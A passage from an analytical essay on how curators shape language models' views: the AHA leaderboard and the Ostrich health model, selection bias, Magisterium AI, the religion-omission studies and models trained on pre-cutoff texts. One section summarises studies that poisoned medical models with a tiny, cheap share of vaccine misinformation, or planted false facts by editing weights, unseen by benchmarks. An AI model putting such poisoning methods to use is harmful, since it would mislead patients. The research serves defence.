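He calls it "a fair assessment" that the leaderboard is somewhat subjective. He says he includes his own models only because few others share his goals, and he would like to replace them gradually. He invites others to contribute sources and questions, and thinks more contributors would make the results more objective. He also tells readers to do their own research.

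A perfect model could have higher average agreement with a set of reference models than a copy of one of them would, if the references made different mistakes. Suppose there are four references, each right on 70% of the questions, with independent errors. A perfect model would agree with each of them 70% of the time. A copy of one reference would always agree with the original, but would agree with each of the others only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time, for an average of 68.5%, slightly below the perfect model. If all four references make the same mistakes, the copy's average rises to 100%.

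Temiz's way of recruiting makes shared mistakes likely. He looks for people with goals like his own, and says he may promote a model to a reference if it scores high and he really likes it. A high score means the model already agrees with the existing references. A doctor who disagreed with them about ivermectin would do more for the leaderboard's objectivity than several new contributors who agreed.

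He also thinks comparisons with other leaderboards support his own. In one article he writes that its results correlate with some and inversely with others, "which supports its legitimacy". In a later post he writes that its results are mostly unrelated to those of other leaderboards, which he thinks makes them valuable. If agreement, disagreement and no relation can all count in the leaderboard's favour, none of them is evidence for it.

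### How to read Ostrich's scores

On the 2025 leaderboard, the original Gemma 3 scored 42 and the fine-tuned version scored 55. If these scores are averages of the +1s and −1s multiplied by 100, agreement with the references rose from 71% to 77.5%. Temiz chose datasets and models for their AHA scores throughout the training, so the increase shows that his method can bring a model closer to his references, but it isn't an independent test of the model's advice.

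The July 2026 model card reports that Ostrich "scored an average of 71% in AHA 2026 evals". It doesn't give the questions, reference models or scoring method for the 2026 version, or a score for the original Qwen models. On the old scale, a score of 71 would be well above any from 2025 and would mean agreement on 85.5% of questions. But the percent sign may mean that 71% is the share of matching answers. That would equal 42 on the old scale, the same as Gemma 3 scored before Temiz trained it. Both comparisons assume that the questions and reference models stayed the same.

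Until Temiz publishes the method, readers cannot tell from the figure how much Ostrich has changed, and on either reading it measures agreement rather than accuracy. The same caution applies to a calculation he made in 2025. He treated an AHA score of 50 as a 10% risk of AI catastrophe and a score of 20 as a 50% risk, then averaged the three models he had tested most recently to get a "probability of doom" of about 20%.

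### Keeping only the favourable studies

Choosing sources by their conclusions can mislead a model even when every source is honest. Suppose researchers have run 20 studies of a herb. If the herb works, each study has an 80% chance of a favourable result, so about 16 will be favourable. If it is useless, each study still has a 5% chance of a favourable result by luck, so about one will be favourable.

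With all 20 studies, anyone can tell the two cases apart. Now a curator keeps only the favourable ones. Whether the herb works or not, every study in the collection supports it. Bayes' rule gives the effect of this on a rational reader:

odds after reading = odds before × P(unanimous support | herb works) / P(unanimous support | herb is useless)

Both probabilities equal 1 because the curator's rule guarantees unanimity whatever the truth is. The unanimity doesn't change the odds, so it isn't evidence.

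Finding any favourable studies in the collection is still slight evidence that the herb works, because a useless herb has a 64% chance of producing at least one in 20 studies, while a working herb is almost certain to. The number of favourable studies would be much stronger evidence, but only if the reader knew how many studies the curator had thrown away.

A language model isn't told the curator's rule for selecting studies. It learns from the share of favourable conclusions, which is 100% whether this collection contains one study or 16. Repeating the single study 16 times would make the two collections look even more alike. The trained model recommends the herb with great confidence because of the curator's rule.

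One test for this kind of selection is whether the curator would treat a study the same way if its result were the opposite. A rule that admits only large randomised trials passes, and so does dropping a fraudulent study. In 2021 a preprint server withdrew an Egyptian study that had reported about 90% fewer deaths among COVID-19 patients on ivermectin, after a reader found duplicated patient records and patients who had died before the study began. Those faults would have been just as serious in a study that found no benefit. A curator fails the test by dropping the TOGETHER trial on the grounds that drug companies must have corrupted it, while keeping smaller and weaker studies because they favour ivermectin.

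Temiz keeps all of a chosen person's ideas, including any he disagrees with, which is less selective than picking single claims. But he chooses people who have an outlook he considers right, and he keeps or discards training runs according to their answers. Filtering runs this way selects for certain conclusions even if he didn't choose the texts for their conclusions. With ivermectin, he would have been more likely to keep a run that moved the model towards yes.

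### Whether mainstream curators do the same

Mainstream sources, including medical research, have a version of this problem too. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US drug regulator to what appeared in journals. The regulator had judged 38 positive, and journals published 37 of them. Of the 36 negative or questionable trials, 22 were never published, and another 11 were published in a form that made them look positive. Journal readers would have thought that 94% of the trials succeeded, but the regulator's figure was 51%.

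This is selection by conclusion on a large scale, and it benefited drug companies, as Adams and Temiz would expect. Any model that learned medicine from those journals absorbed the distortion without its developer doing anything. Turner and colleagues could measure the distortion because a regulator held a list of every trial, including the failures, but no such list exists of the sources that Temiz or Adams considered and rejected.

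Online platforms have also removed text and video because of their conclusions. During the pandemic, YouTube banned videos that contradicted health authorities on COVID-19. Facebook removed posts claiming that the virus was man-made until May 2021, when the question came to seem more open. Material that platforms delete is less likely to reach a training corpus, so these rules may have made opinion look more unanimous in later models' sources than it was. Temiz used banned videos partly in response to this. It is reasonable to want a record of what the platforms removed, although a ban is not evidence that a video was right.

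The quality filters described earlier mostly choose pages by style and subject, which is a different kind of bias from Temiz's. Fine-tuning is closer to what Temiz does, because developers choose or write example answers that reach particular conclusions, such as that vaccines don't cause autism, and leave out ones that conclude the opposite. OpenAI's Solaiman and Dennison did this openly with their 80 texts.

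One defence of this practice is that nobody can reconsider every question from the beginning, and a textbook that omits the case for a flat earth does its readers no harm. When people have already weighed the evidence by methods that could have supported either conclusion, a curator can teach the result directly. The large ivermectin trials, for example, could have found a benefit, and some of the people who ran them hoped for one. But neither mainstream nor dissenting curators can treat agreement among the texts they selected as further proof. A mainstream model's certainty about vaccines repeats epidemiologists' conclusions, so it is only as reliable as their studies.

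Temiz's model card makes the mistake when it quotes Ostrich at length on the dangers of badly curated AI, including the line that there is "No way to trace who decided what gets included or excluded". Temiz selected the texts that Ostrich learned its views from, so its agreement with him is not evidence for his case. The same criticism also applies to Ostrich, because he describes its training texts only in outline.

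### Small doses of misinformation and the tests that miss them

Ostrich's curator set out to change its health advice, but much smaller amounts of bad text can affect a model even when its developers have no such aim. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on the Pile after replacing a small share of it with false medical articles written by another language model. In one test, they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation. The 2,000 articles cost $5 to generate and raised the amount of harmful content in the model's medical answers by 4.8%.

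The increase was modest, and the models were far smaller than today's best. Larger amounts of false text did more damage. The small amount needed is striking, because the open web surely contains more than one false sentence about vaccines in every 100,000. Fine-tuning can concentrate such text much further, because the curator supplies all of the material.

The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the standard benchmarks for medical AI. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (2024), Han, Nebelung and colleagues found something similar when they planted false biomedical facts by directly editing about 1% of a model's weights. The model's performance on other medical tasks stayed about the same.

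It isn't surprising that the benchmarks miss this, since a model could pass a medical exam and still tell its users to get ivermectin. MedQA, a widely used set of questions in the style of medical licensing exams, has 1,273 questions in its English test set. Most ask for a diagnosis or the next step in treating a described patient, and few touch on disputes about vaccines or herbs. If ten did, and fine-tuning made a model get all ten wrong, its score would drop by 0.8 percentage points, which is easy to mistake for noise.

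Tone may matter as well as content. Accurate food safety advice made a model more gullible when it was written in the style of a wellness magazine. If natural health writing often has that style, training on it might make a model more gullible even if a curator removed every false statement. Nobody has tested Ostrich or Enoch for this.

Sally, another health model, is a fine-tune of Qwen3-14B built around a particular diet for metabolic health. Its makers' *Sally Metabolic-Health LLM Leaderboard* reports general medical knowledge and adherence to the diet separately. It tests the first on four standard medical benchmarks and the second by how often the model prefers answers that follow the diet's rules, on subjects such as oat milk and low-fat dairy. It also reports how reliably the model refuses to recommend fasting to pregnant women or people with type 1 diabetes, who could be harmed by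 such advice. Like a high AHA score, a high adherence score isn't evidence that the advice is correct.

A useful test of Ostrich or Enoch would ask neutral questions about contested treatments that have been studied in large trials. Doctors and the projects' curators could agree on the questions before anyone saw the models' answers, and graders who didn't know which model wrote each answer could then check them against the trial results. The AHA leaderboard already has plenty of suitable questions, but it needs an answer key that doesn't come from models its curator admires.

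## Magisterium AI and Ephrem, systems built on Catholic teaching

A chatbot that reports what the Catholic Church teaches has an easier task than Ostrich. Whether ivermectin works against COVID-19 doesn't depend on what any authority says, but the Church's own documents can settle most questions about what the Church teaches, as distinct from whether the teaching is true.

Magisterium AI, which the technology company Longbeard launched in July 2023, answers questions about Catholicism and lists its sources. "Magisterium" is the Latin term for the Church's teaching authority and for the body of its teaching. About 510,000 people had used the system at least once by April 2025, according to company figures in Ang's *Magisterium AI in Theological Inquiry and Religious Education* (2025). Ang teaches at a pontifical university in Rome, and Longbeard supplied confidential material for the study,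 including more than 350 user comments. Rivals include Truthly, an app with a Catholic chatbot, and Acutis AI, whose co-founder discusses Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI in Heatherington's *Acutis AI co-founder explores 'Magnifica Humanitas,' Pope's call for digital disciples* (2026).

### What "trained on Church documents" means

Forbes' *This Startup Is Building ChatGPT For Catholics* reports that Magisterium AI relies on existing Gemini and GPT models but is "trained" on over 32,000 Catholic texts. Shadle (2024), in *Faith, Reason, and Artificial Intelligence*, uses the same word, in quotation marks. Longbeard's founder, Matthew Harvey Sanders, said in a London lecture in December 2025 that the company had to build something "trained not on the noise of the world", and later called Magisterium AI a "compound AI system" that consults a curated database. China Christian Daily's *Magisterium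 AI vs Large Language Models* (2025) similarly describes it as standard AI models with an added special database and safety features.

These descriptions fit retrieval, not fine-tuning. A Google or OpenAI model writes the answer from passages in the store, and its weights probably stay as they were. (Longbeard could also have fine-tuned a model through a commercial service, but nothing in these accounts requires it.)

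The general model therefore contributes a good deal to the answers. Ang asked whether a Catholic should watch *Titanic* or *Game of Thrones* and got detailed, well-informed replies about both. Church documents are unlikely to cover the plot of *Game of Thrones*, so the model presumably learned it in pretraining. When asked about *Conclave*, a 2024 film, the system relied largely on web search results. Seven months later, Sanders told his London audience that Magisterium AI "does not scour the open internet". Longbeard may have changed the system in between, or Sanders may have been simplifying.

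The references don't always cover the whole answer either. Canon law reserves ordination to bishops, but between 1400 and 1489 three popes allowed certain abbots, who were only priests, to ordain their own monks. Ang asked Magisterium AI how this could be, and its answer was that the exceptions met the needs of monastic communities. Ang found this plausible, but the answer cited only the Code of Canon Law, so a reader could check the rule but not the explanation.

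Longbeard was less careful about such gaps in its early publicity. Hot Air's *Theology and the AI Machine* (2024) quotes Sanders's claim that Magisterium AI "doesn't hallucinate". By the 2025 lecture, he was telling users, "Never take an AI's word on faith alone."

### Who decides what goes in

The same Hot Air post gives an early count of 456 documents, including the Bible, the Catechism (the Church's official summary of its teaching) and 90 encyclicals. By April 2024, according to USCCB's *Catholic chat bot*, the store held over 5,700 official Church documents and over 2,300 works of theology and philosophy, about 8,000 in all. Later counts were 26,323 in April 2025 (Ang), 27,000 in July 2025 (The Washington Post's *A Catholic AI app promises answers for the faithful. Can it succeed?*), over 29,000 in December 2025 (Sanders) and over 32,000 in 2026 (Forbes).

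Longbeard decides which texts to include, with advice from clergy. In 2023 Fr Philip Larrey, a philosopher at the Pontifical Lateran University, chaired its Product Advisory Board, and Religion News Service reported that the company carefully curated the texts. Users can suggest documents through a form. Ang had access to the company's internal material but still considers it an open question who is competent to choose the texts.

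Users disagree about which sources to include. One wanted only official teaching, without popes' remarks to journalists on aeroplanes or statements by Catholic medical associations. Over 6% of the comments made the opposite complaint, that official documents alone can't answer many questions about scripture, liturgy or Church history. Ang sides with the second group and points out that a pope could in principle define a doctrine at a press conference on an aeroplane, since what matters is the content and the pope's intention. Ang also recommends adding "sound" textbooks of philosophy, theology and history. But someone has to judge which textbooks are sound, and Catholic theologians of different schools would choose different ones.

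### Ranking documents of unequal authority

Catholic theology grades its own statements by how much authority they carry. At the top are solemn definitions by a pope or a council, which the Church holds to be infallible. Most of what popes and bishops teach ranks below these and calls for what canon law terms "a religious submission of the intellect and will". Practical judgments and permissions rank lower still. The Second Vatican Council taught that the weight of a papal teaching can be judged from the kind of document, how often popes repeat the doctrine, and how they express it.

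A basic retrieval system does not account for the Church's grades of authority. It ranks passages by how similar their meaning is to the question. If a journal article scores 0.85 and a council document scores 0.80, the article ranks first. If the software multiplies each score by a weight for authority, say 0.5 for the article and 1 for the council document, the article's score drops to 0.425 and the council document ranks first. Somebody has to choose those weights, because the Church does not assign numbers to its grades.

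Ang proposes three rules for ranking the documents, though as advice to developers and not as a description of what the system does:

- Recency: the 1983 Code of Canon Law should outrank the 1917 Code, and the current wording of a Catechism paragraph should replace the old one.
- Authority: age alone shouldn't count against Augustine or Aquinas, whose works often deserve priority over those of later, lesser theologians.
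- Form: a truth may need new wording when the original language has dated.

The last rule came from a complaint. In July 2023 a user asked why women cannot be priests, and Magisterium AI cited Aquinas's statement that women are in a "state of subjection". (Aquinas's followers compiled that part of the *Summa*, an appendix, after his death, and Ang notes that the phrase may not be his.) By May 2025 Magisterium AI answered the same question by citing the Catechism and a 1994 letter by John Paul II, and did not mention subjection. Longbeard could defend the change on the grounds that a papal letter outranks a medieval appendix, regardless of which sounds better today. But a user who wants to know how the Church used to justify the rule now gets a less complete answer.

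Users also have limited control over the ranking. Ang asked the system about blessings and told it to ignore *Fiducia Supplicans*, the 2023 Vatican declaration that allows priests to bless same-sex couples, but it cited the declaration anyway.

### The question about women deacons

The sharpest published criticism is a Religion News Service opinion piece, *The dangers of letting AI represent Catholic teaching*. Its writer asked Magisterium AI three times what the Church teaches about women deacons. The system answered that the Church "definitively teaches that women cannot be ordained deacons", and drew part of its argument from two recent articles in a conservative academic journal.

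The critic is right about the word "definitively". In December 2025 a Vatican study commission opposed ordaining women as deacons but said its judgment was not definitive, so a reader who trusted the answer would have wrongly thought the debate was closed. The critic also objects to the claim that deacons, like priests and bishops, represent Christ as head of the Church. Canon law supports this objection too, because Benedict XVI amended it in 2009 to reserve that role to bishops and priests.

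The piece also suggests that the system's "programmers and bots" look for documents they like and ignore the rest, but one question isn't enough to show that. A search by similarity could have picked the two articles because they discuss women deacons at length, while the official texts discuss them only briefly. The piece also reports that the system gave plain Catholic teaching on COVID-19 vaccines and homosexuality. Whatever the reason for the selection, the remedy would be to label a journal article as a theologian's opinion wherever it appears in an answer.

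Ang's own tests were more favorable to Magisterium AI. Ang put three difficult questions to it, ChatGPT, Truthly and Google's Gemini. Ang preferred Magisterium AI to ChatGPT on whether all religions lead to God and on the abbots, where ChatGPT wrongly said such ordinations were invalid. Gemini declined to answer two of the questions but did well on the abbots. These results are little more than informed impressions, because there were only three questions and Ang was the only judge and knew which system had written each answer.

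### Ephrem, a model that checks other models

Sanders says users soon began asking Magisterium AI about their own moral and personal problems, which it wasn't built for. This prompted him to start work on Ephrem, a small language model that Longbeard expects to launch in 2027. Ephrem will suggest readings, prayers, habits and virtues to suit a user's situation.

In the lecture, Sanders described Ephrem as a model that runs on a home computer and keeps the family's calendar, emails and health records there. When a question is too hard for it, Ephrem removes the user's name and location and sends the question to a large model in the cloud. It then compares the reply with a collection of Catholic texts. If the reply conflicts with the texts, Ephrem shows the user both views, along the lines of "This is what the world says, but here is what the Church teaches." In his example, the cloud model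 treats suffering as meaningless, and Ephrem would respond with the Catholic view that suffering can be redemptive.

Showing both answers is a good feature of the plan because the user can see the disagreement and who is on each side, whereas a fine-tuned model would give only one answer. The comparison will be difficult because Ephrem has to determine what the Church teaches before it can spot a conflict. A small model that repeated the answer about women deacons would correct a large model that had got it right. A check for contradictions will also miss anything the cloud model leaves out, since advice on grief that never mentions prayer doesn't contradict Catholic teaching.

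### Sanders's case for a Catholic model

Sanders gives three reasons for building Ephrem. First, he says general models reason from "the statistical average of the internet", which includes every conspiracy theory and "every expression of moral relativism". Second, he says that "Infrastructure always carries a worldview" and that whoever owns a system decides what it will output (Shiner, 2026, *Catholic AI leader likes new tech's chances to serve evangelization*). Longbeard is a longtime sponsor of Crux, which published the interview. Third, he thinks Catholic texts are so consistent that a small model can be trained on them cheaply.

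The first claim is partly wrong, because developers discard most of the web before training, and fine-tuning then moves a model further from the average of what remains. His complaint still holds, though, because no Catholic authority had any part in the choices that shaped the model. The point about infrastructure is stronger, and it also applies to Magisterium AI. If Google or OpenAI changed how its model handles questions about abortion, Magisterium AI's answers could change even if the store did not. Ephrem would reduce that dependence, except for the questions it sends to the cloud.

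Sanders calls the Catholic dataset "Radically Consistent" and says that it "does not contradict itself". His main example is teaching about the nature of God, on which Catholic texts are probably much more consistent than most collections of that size. They are less consistent on the death penalty. Aquinas wrote that killing a criminal who endangers the community is "praiseworthy and advantageous". The 1997 Catechism still allowed executions where nothing else could protect people, but added that such cases were very rare. In 2018 Pope Francis revised the paragraph to call the death penalty "inadmissible".

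Ang asked Magisterium AI to reconcile Aquinas with the revised Catechism on the death penalty. Its answer was that doctrine develops, that the Church now has a deeper appreciation of human dignity, and that modern states can protect the public in other ways. ChatGPT and Truthly gave similar but less thorough answers. Many Catholics accept this explanation, and the Vatican presented the revision the same way. Some Catholic scholars objected that if execution is an attack on human dignity, it must have been one in the thirteenth century too.

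However that dispute is settled, one text says that the state may execute criminals and another says that it may not. If 30 of 50 training texts allow execution, next-token training pushes the model towards a 60% probability of answering that it is allowed, which was not the Church's position in any century. The model can do better only if it also learns which text is later and which has more authority, so the curator has to include that information in the training data.

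Religious liberty and usury raise the same difficulty. In 1864 Pius IX condemned the proposition that everyone is free to profess whatever religion they judge to be true, and in 1965 the Second Vatican Council declared a right to religious freedom. In 1745 Benedict XIV condemned charging interest merely for making a loan, while current canon law requires Church administrators to pay the interest on their loans on time. Theologians have ways to reconcile each pair, but their arguments are in other texts, so a model trained only on these statements would get conflicting signals.

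Consistency makes text easier to learn from, but Krestnikov's small models could learn a consistent false rule about as readily as correct mathematics. This supports Sanders's claim about efficiency but undermines his conclusion that "We have a technical advantage because we have the Truth," since any coherent school of thought would have the same advantage, even if it were mistaken.

If the 32,000 documents average 10,000 tokens (a guess, since they range from short messages to whole books), they total 320 million tokens. Ai2 trained Olmo 3 on 5.9 trillion tokens, over 18,000 times as many. Longbeard is scanning whole libraries in Rome and will have much more text than those documents contain. But a model that manages calendars and talks about health records will also need a lot of ordinary text, so Ephrem will probably start from a general model or a general corpus and inherit some of its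 stance.

### How often models mention religion

Researchers at four religious universities have tested part of Sanders's complaint. The Consortium for Evaluating Faith and Ethics in AI (CEFE-AI) brings together Baylor (Baptist), Brigham Young (Latter-day Saint), Notre Dame (Catholic) and Yeshiva (Jewish). Sinai and Synapses reports that the idea came from the Latter-day Saint church. According to Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith*, the consortium's May 2026 survey found that Americans expected religion in answers to life questions 45% to 59% of the time, depending on the topic. Models mentioned it 5% to 16% of the time.

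For *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026), Wingate, Carty and colleagues collected 343 questions, 205 from WildChat and the rest from religious organisations and universities. The questions, such as "How to practice forgiveness?" and "How do I recover from the worst heartbreak?", are not directly about religion. The researchers paid 1,125 American adults to rate ten questions each on whether they would expect an answer to refer to religious ideas, practices or leaders, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes). They also put the questions to 27 models with no system prompt, and used Gemini 3.1 Pro to judge whether each answer mentioned religion. On the final benchmark, the models mentioned religion in 8.4% of answers on average.

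The study's design makes the gap look larger than it would be for a random sample of questions. The filter for the WildChat questions kept only those where "religion likely SHOULD be part" of a good answer. The researchers then chose the 150 of the 343 questions with the greatest mismatch between people and models. Each question had only 32 or 33 ratings, so some of the 150 were chosen partly because their raters happened to expect more religion than most people do.

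The survey asked about questions that come up "in conversation between two ordinary people", rather than in conversation with a chatbot. The typical rating across the questions was 3, or "maybe", but a BYU press release reported that "most people expect religious perspectives". Wingate and colleagues explain how they converted the models' scores to yes or no, but not which of people's ratings they counted as yes. If they counted "maybe" as yes, the 45% to 59% range overstates how many people expected religion.

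The paper's description implies that any mention of a religious leader earned full credit, but the judge was stricter. The paper presents one answer, about a year of mistakes, as not mentioning religion, even though it recommends talking to "a therapist, counselor, spiritual advisor, or trusted mentor". The paper also says that models bring up religion more for abstract questions than for practical troubles such as grief. The figures Axios published show the opposite pattern, with 16% for grief and loss, the highest of the topics it lists, and 5% for ethics.

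Despite these reservations, models seem to leave religion out of advice where many people would find it useful. Wingate and colleagues note that the published rules of OpenAI and Anthropic hardly mention religion, and they suggest that safety policies and training incentives favour secular, therapeutic advice. Nobody has tested this explanation, but if it is right, fine-tuning is a likelier cause than pretraining, since the internet contains plenty of religion.

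### Why expectation is not a standard of truth

For the question "How old is the universe?", the binarised human score was 0.65, so about two thirds of respondents apparently expected some religious content. GPT-5.4 answered 13.8 billion years and explained how cosmologists measure it. That answer is correct and complete, but the researchers present it as an omission because it doesn't mention creation stories or young-earth creationism. Respondents' expectations have no bearing on the age of the universe, and adding young-earth views as an alternative would make the answer worse.

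Expectations matter more when the question is about how to live. Many people who have lost a parent turn to a priest or to prayer, so a model could usefully ask a grieving person whether they would like advice of that kind. Wingate and colleagues recommend something similar. But popularity doesn't show that the advice is good, and the figure depends on who answers. More religious respondents expected more religion, so the same survey in Denmark or Indonesia would produce a different target for the same models.

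The consortium's second study complicates the idea that general models are simply biased towards secularism. Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, had a simulated user say that they had belonged to one religion all their life and now felt drawn to another. They tried all 182 ordered pairs of 14 groups, including atheists and agnostics, on 20 models. GPT-5.4 then scored each reply from 1 (strongly discouraging) to 7 (strongly encouraging), and its scores agreed closely with those of six people on a sample of 28 replies. For each model they calculated

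asymmetry = (1/R) Σ |J − L|

where R is the number of groups, J is the average score for joining a group and L the average score for leaving it. If a model's replies score 5 for joining the Catholic Church and 3 for leaving it, Catholicism adds 2 to the sum.

Every model treated some groups differently from others. On average, the replies were most favourable to Catholics, Bahá'ís and Sikhs, and least favourable to atheists, agnostics and Jehovah's Witnesses. So the kinds of model that rarely suggest prayer also tend to encourage people to become Catholic and discourage them from becoming atheists. Israelsen and colleagues don't call this bias, because religions differ in how they accept members and what they ask of them. The results still count against any claim that general models steer people away from the Catholic Church.

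Newer models don't always answer questions about religion more accurately either. In slides shown at the G20 Interfaith Forum (2026), accuracy on 1,300 questions about Latter-day Saint history and doctrine sometimes falls from one model to the next. Deseret News (2026) reports that the consortium hopes to share such findings with AI companies.

### Traditions without one central authority

Catholicism is a fairly easy case for a curator, because one institution can say which texts are official. *FaithfulBench* (2026), a test of whether AI advice upholds or undermines a user's professed faith, ties each of its 76 Catholic scenarios to a paragraph of the Catechism, which it describes as the Church's own summary and "not one school's manual". The test still needed other sources for a pastoral tone, such as the *Spiritual Exercises* of Ignatius and the *Imitation of Christ*.

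Sunni Islam has no pope or equivalent of the Catechism. It has four main schools of law, the Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali, and each recognises the others as legitimate. They agree on the essentials and differ on many practical points. For example, if a man who has washed for prayer touches his wife's hand, the Shafi'i school requires him to wash again, the Hanafi school does not, and in the other two it generally depends on whether he felt desire. Most Shia Muslims follow another school, the Ja'fari, and rely on different collections of the Prophet's sayings.

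A model fine-tuned on manuals from all the schools would tend to give the most common answer in the training text, which might be wrong for the person asking. It might also combine rules from different schools in a way that none of them accepts. Training on one school's manuals would give consistent answers, but users might not realise that the curator had picked a school for them. With retrieval, a developer can label each passage by school, and the system can then prompt users for the school they follow or list the answers side by side.

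*Improving LLM Reliability with RAG in Religious Question-Answering* (2024) presents MufassirQAS, a retrieval system for questions about Islam. Its name comes from the Arabic word for a scholar who interprets the Quran. The work has a good motive, since people have long exploited others' ignorance by distorting religious teachings. The paper calls for "direct, clear, and unambiguous access to trustworthy sources, independent of human intermediaries". Retrieval can show users the sources, but it still depends on intermediaries, because someone has to decide which translations, commentaries and legal works are trustworthy. Where the schools differ, an unambiguous answer has to leave some of them out.

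The difference between Catholicism and Islam here is one of degree. The Catholic Church has a procedure for closing a question, but it hasn't used that procedure on women deacons, so on that question a Catholic system needs to report more than one view, just as an Islamic one does.

### What religious leaders have asked for

PBS News' *To make AI morally good, tech companies are turning to religion* (2026) reports that AI companies have begun to consult leaders of various faiths about how their models should behave, and that executives acknowledge laboratories can't answer moral questions alone.

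In public, religious leaders have mostly asked for accuracy, respect and human control. Gerrit Gong, a senior leader of the Latter-day Saint church, told a summit that AI must portray religions accurately and respectfully (KSL, *How does AI feel about faith?*). He also wants the wisdom of the world's religious and ethical traditions to "anchor AI". In Shiner's *Catholic AI* (2026), Cardinal Michael Czerny, who heads the Vatican's commission on AI, says that technologies are "never neutral" because they bear the marks of their developers. He asks that humans remain responsible for any lethal decision in war. In 2020, Microsoft and IBM joined the Pontifical Academy for Life in signing the Rome Call for AI Ethics, which commits them to six principles, including transparency, impartiality and reliability.

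None of these requests would require a general model to teach Catholic or Latter-day Saint doctrine as true. A company could meet Gong's request for accuracy by correcting its models' mistakes about each religion's beliefs. Anchoring AI in the world's traditions is harder because they disagree, and a company that consults several still has to decide which advice to follow.

Sanders wants the Vatican commission to use Catholic scholars and universities to build an authoritative test of how faithful AI models are to Church teaching. Such a test would avoid the main fault of the AHA leaderboard if the scholars wrote the questions and the answer key without help from the companies whose models they were grading. It would also have to mark some questions as open. A model that called the ordination of women deacons definitively impossible should lose points, even if every grader agreed with that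 conclusion.

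## Models that know only texts from before a chosen year

Ostrich and Magisterium AI both start from general models, so some of their output reflects pretraining data that their curators did not choose. Other researchers avoid this by training a model from scratch on texts published before a chosen year. They control nearly all of the training data, but they select it mainly by date and pick few texts individually, so it includes both good and bad authorities.

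Most of these projects are meant to help historical research. Modern models are trained on accounts of how events turned out, and Göttlich, Loibner and Voth argue in *History LLMs* that no prompt can fully remove the resulting hindsight. They named their family of models, Ranke-4B, after Leopold von Ranke, the historian who wanted to show the past as it actually was.

### Four models and their texts

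*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, the largest model trained only on texts from before a chosen year that its developers knew of when they released it in April 2026. They trained it on English books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law from before 1931, because works up to the end of 1930 are in the public domain in the United States. TypewriterLM's corpus, described in *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026), ends in 1913, the last year before the First World War. TimeCapsule's corpus, described in *TIMECAPSULE* (Grigorian and Yaghoobian, 2026), ends in 1875, just before the invention of the telephone.

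| Model | Parameters | Corpus | Dates of the texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | Up to 1930 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens | 1700 to 1913 |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | Up to cutoffs between 1913 and 1946 |
| TimeCapsule | 1.2 billion | 16 billion words | 1800 to 1875 |

Even talkie's corpus is less than a twentieth the size of Olmo 3's. The cutoff is also only the latest date in the corpus, so a "1913 model" doesn't represent the state of knowledge in 1913. Most of TypewriterLM's text comes from the nineteenth century, and a theory that specialists had dropped by 1900 can still appear in it more often than its replacement.

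Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" of talkie on recent web pages, with the same design and the same amount of computation. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) compared the two on questions whose answers came from texts published between 1831 and 1930. They measured how often each model gave the period answer a higher probability than wrong or anachronistic alternatives. On fill-in-the-blank questions, talkie did so 39.5% of the time and the twin 18.2%. On knowledge and inference questions, the figures were 44.0% and 34.1%. As with the two encyclopedias, the difference comes from the training text, which here is all of the pretraining data. However, when models wrote their own answers, commercial models did better than the historical ones.

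### Teaching an old model to converse

A model pretrained on old books still needs fine-tuning before it can converse, but modern example conversations would bring back what the cutoff was meant to exclude. The developer of Mr. Chatterbox, a small Victorian model, first tried to use dialogue from plays by Oscar Wilde and George Bernard Shaw, but found too little of it and ended up using conversations written by Claude Haiku and GPT-4o-mini. In *Mr. Chatterbox is a (weak) Victorian-era ethically trained model*, Willison (2026) thinks this weakens the claim that the model had no training inputs from after 1899.

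Luo and colleagues set a much stricter rule for TypewriterLM. They built each example answer from a passage p in a document from before 1913, and accepted it only if every word belonged to

V(p) ∪ A

where V(p) is the set of words in the passage and A is a short list of function words such as "the" and "thou". Any number in the answer also had to appear in the passage. Software discarded answers that broke the rule, with some allowance for word endings and scanning errors.

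A language model ranked the accepted answers for quality, and the researchers kept the best 1,000. Claude Opus then wrote a question for each answer, and people checked the questions for knowledge from after the cutoff year. The researchers added 30 longer dialogues, half of them from parliamentary debates and the rest from catechisms and literary works. They then used the first 1,000 examples to train TypewriterLM to write questions itself, which produced another 287,860 pairs that passed a language model's check for coherence.

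The rule stops an answer from mentioning antibiotics, but it checks words, not claims. If a passage says women are not fit for university, an answer that says they are fit would pass, because every word in it is in the passage. Human reviewers might catch such a reversal among 1,000 examples, but they could hardly read 287,860. The language model that ranked the answers could also have ranked those that suit modern taste higher.

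In a comparison judged by GPT-4o-mini, the version of TypewriterLM trained on the small set won 46.5% of the time against GPT-1900, which learned to converse from answers that modern models had written freely. The strict rule therefore seems to reduce quality only a little, though TypewriterLM has more than twice as many parameters as GPT-1900, which may hide some of the loss.

Levine and colleagues relied more on modern models. They first fine-tuned talkie on question-and-answer pairs drawn from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias, letter-writing guides and similar books. They then used preference training, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 judging how well the model followed instructions, and talkie's average score rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they had Claude Opus 4.6 hold conversations with talkie, and fine-tuned talkie on a selection of those conversations.

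Levine and colleagues acknowledge that this feedback makes talkie's behaviour less true to its period. After preference training, an earlier version with 7 billion parameters was "speaking in listicles". A slight softening of the model's opinions about women or empire would be much harder to notice than a bulleted list in a voice supposedly from 1930. They hope to use historical models as the judges in future.

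### Knowledge from after the cutoff

Facts from after the chosen year are easier to detect than later values, and they have turned up in several of these models. The smaller talkie correctly named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed New Deal laws, with some wrong dates. The full-sized version also has some knowledge of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

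Luo and colleagues measured this leakage with 1,744 events from Wikipedia's timelines of the eighteenth to twenty-first centuries. They described each event to a model and asked what it was and when it happened. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which had also helped select the events, judged the answers. The table shows how often a model added at least one correct detail that wasn't in the question.

| Model | Events before its cutoff | Events after its cutoff |
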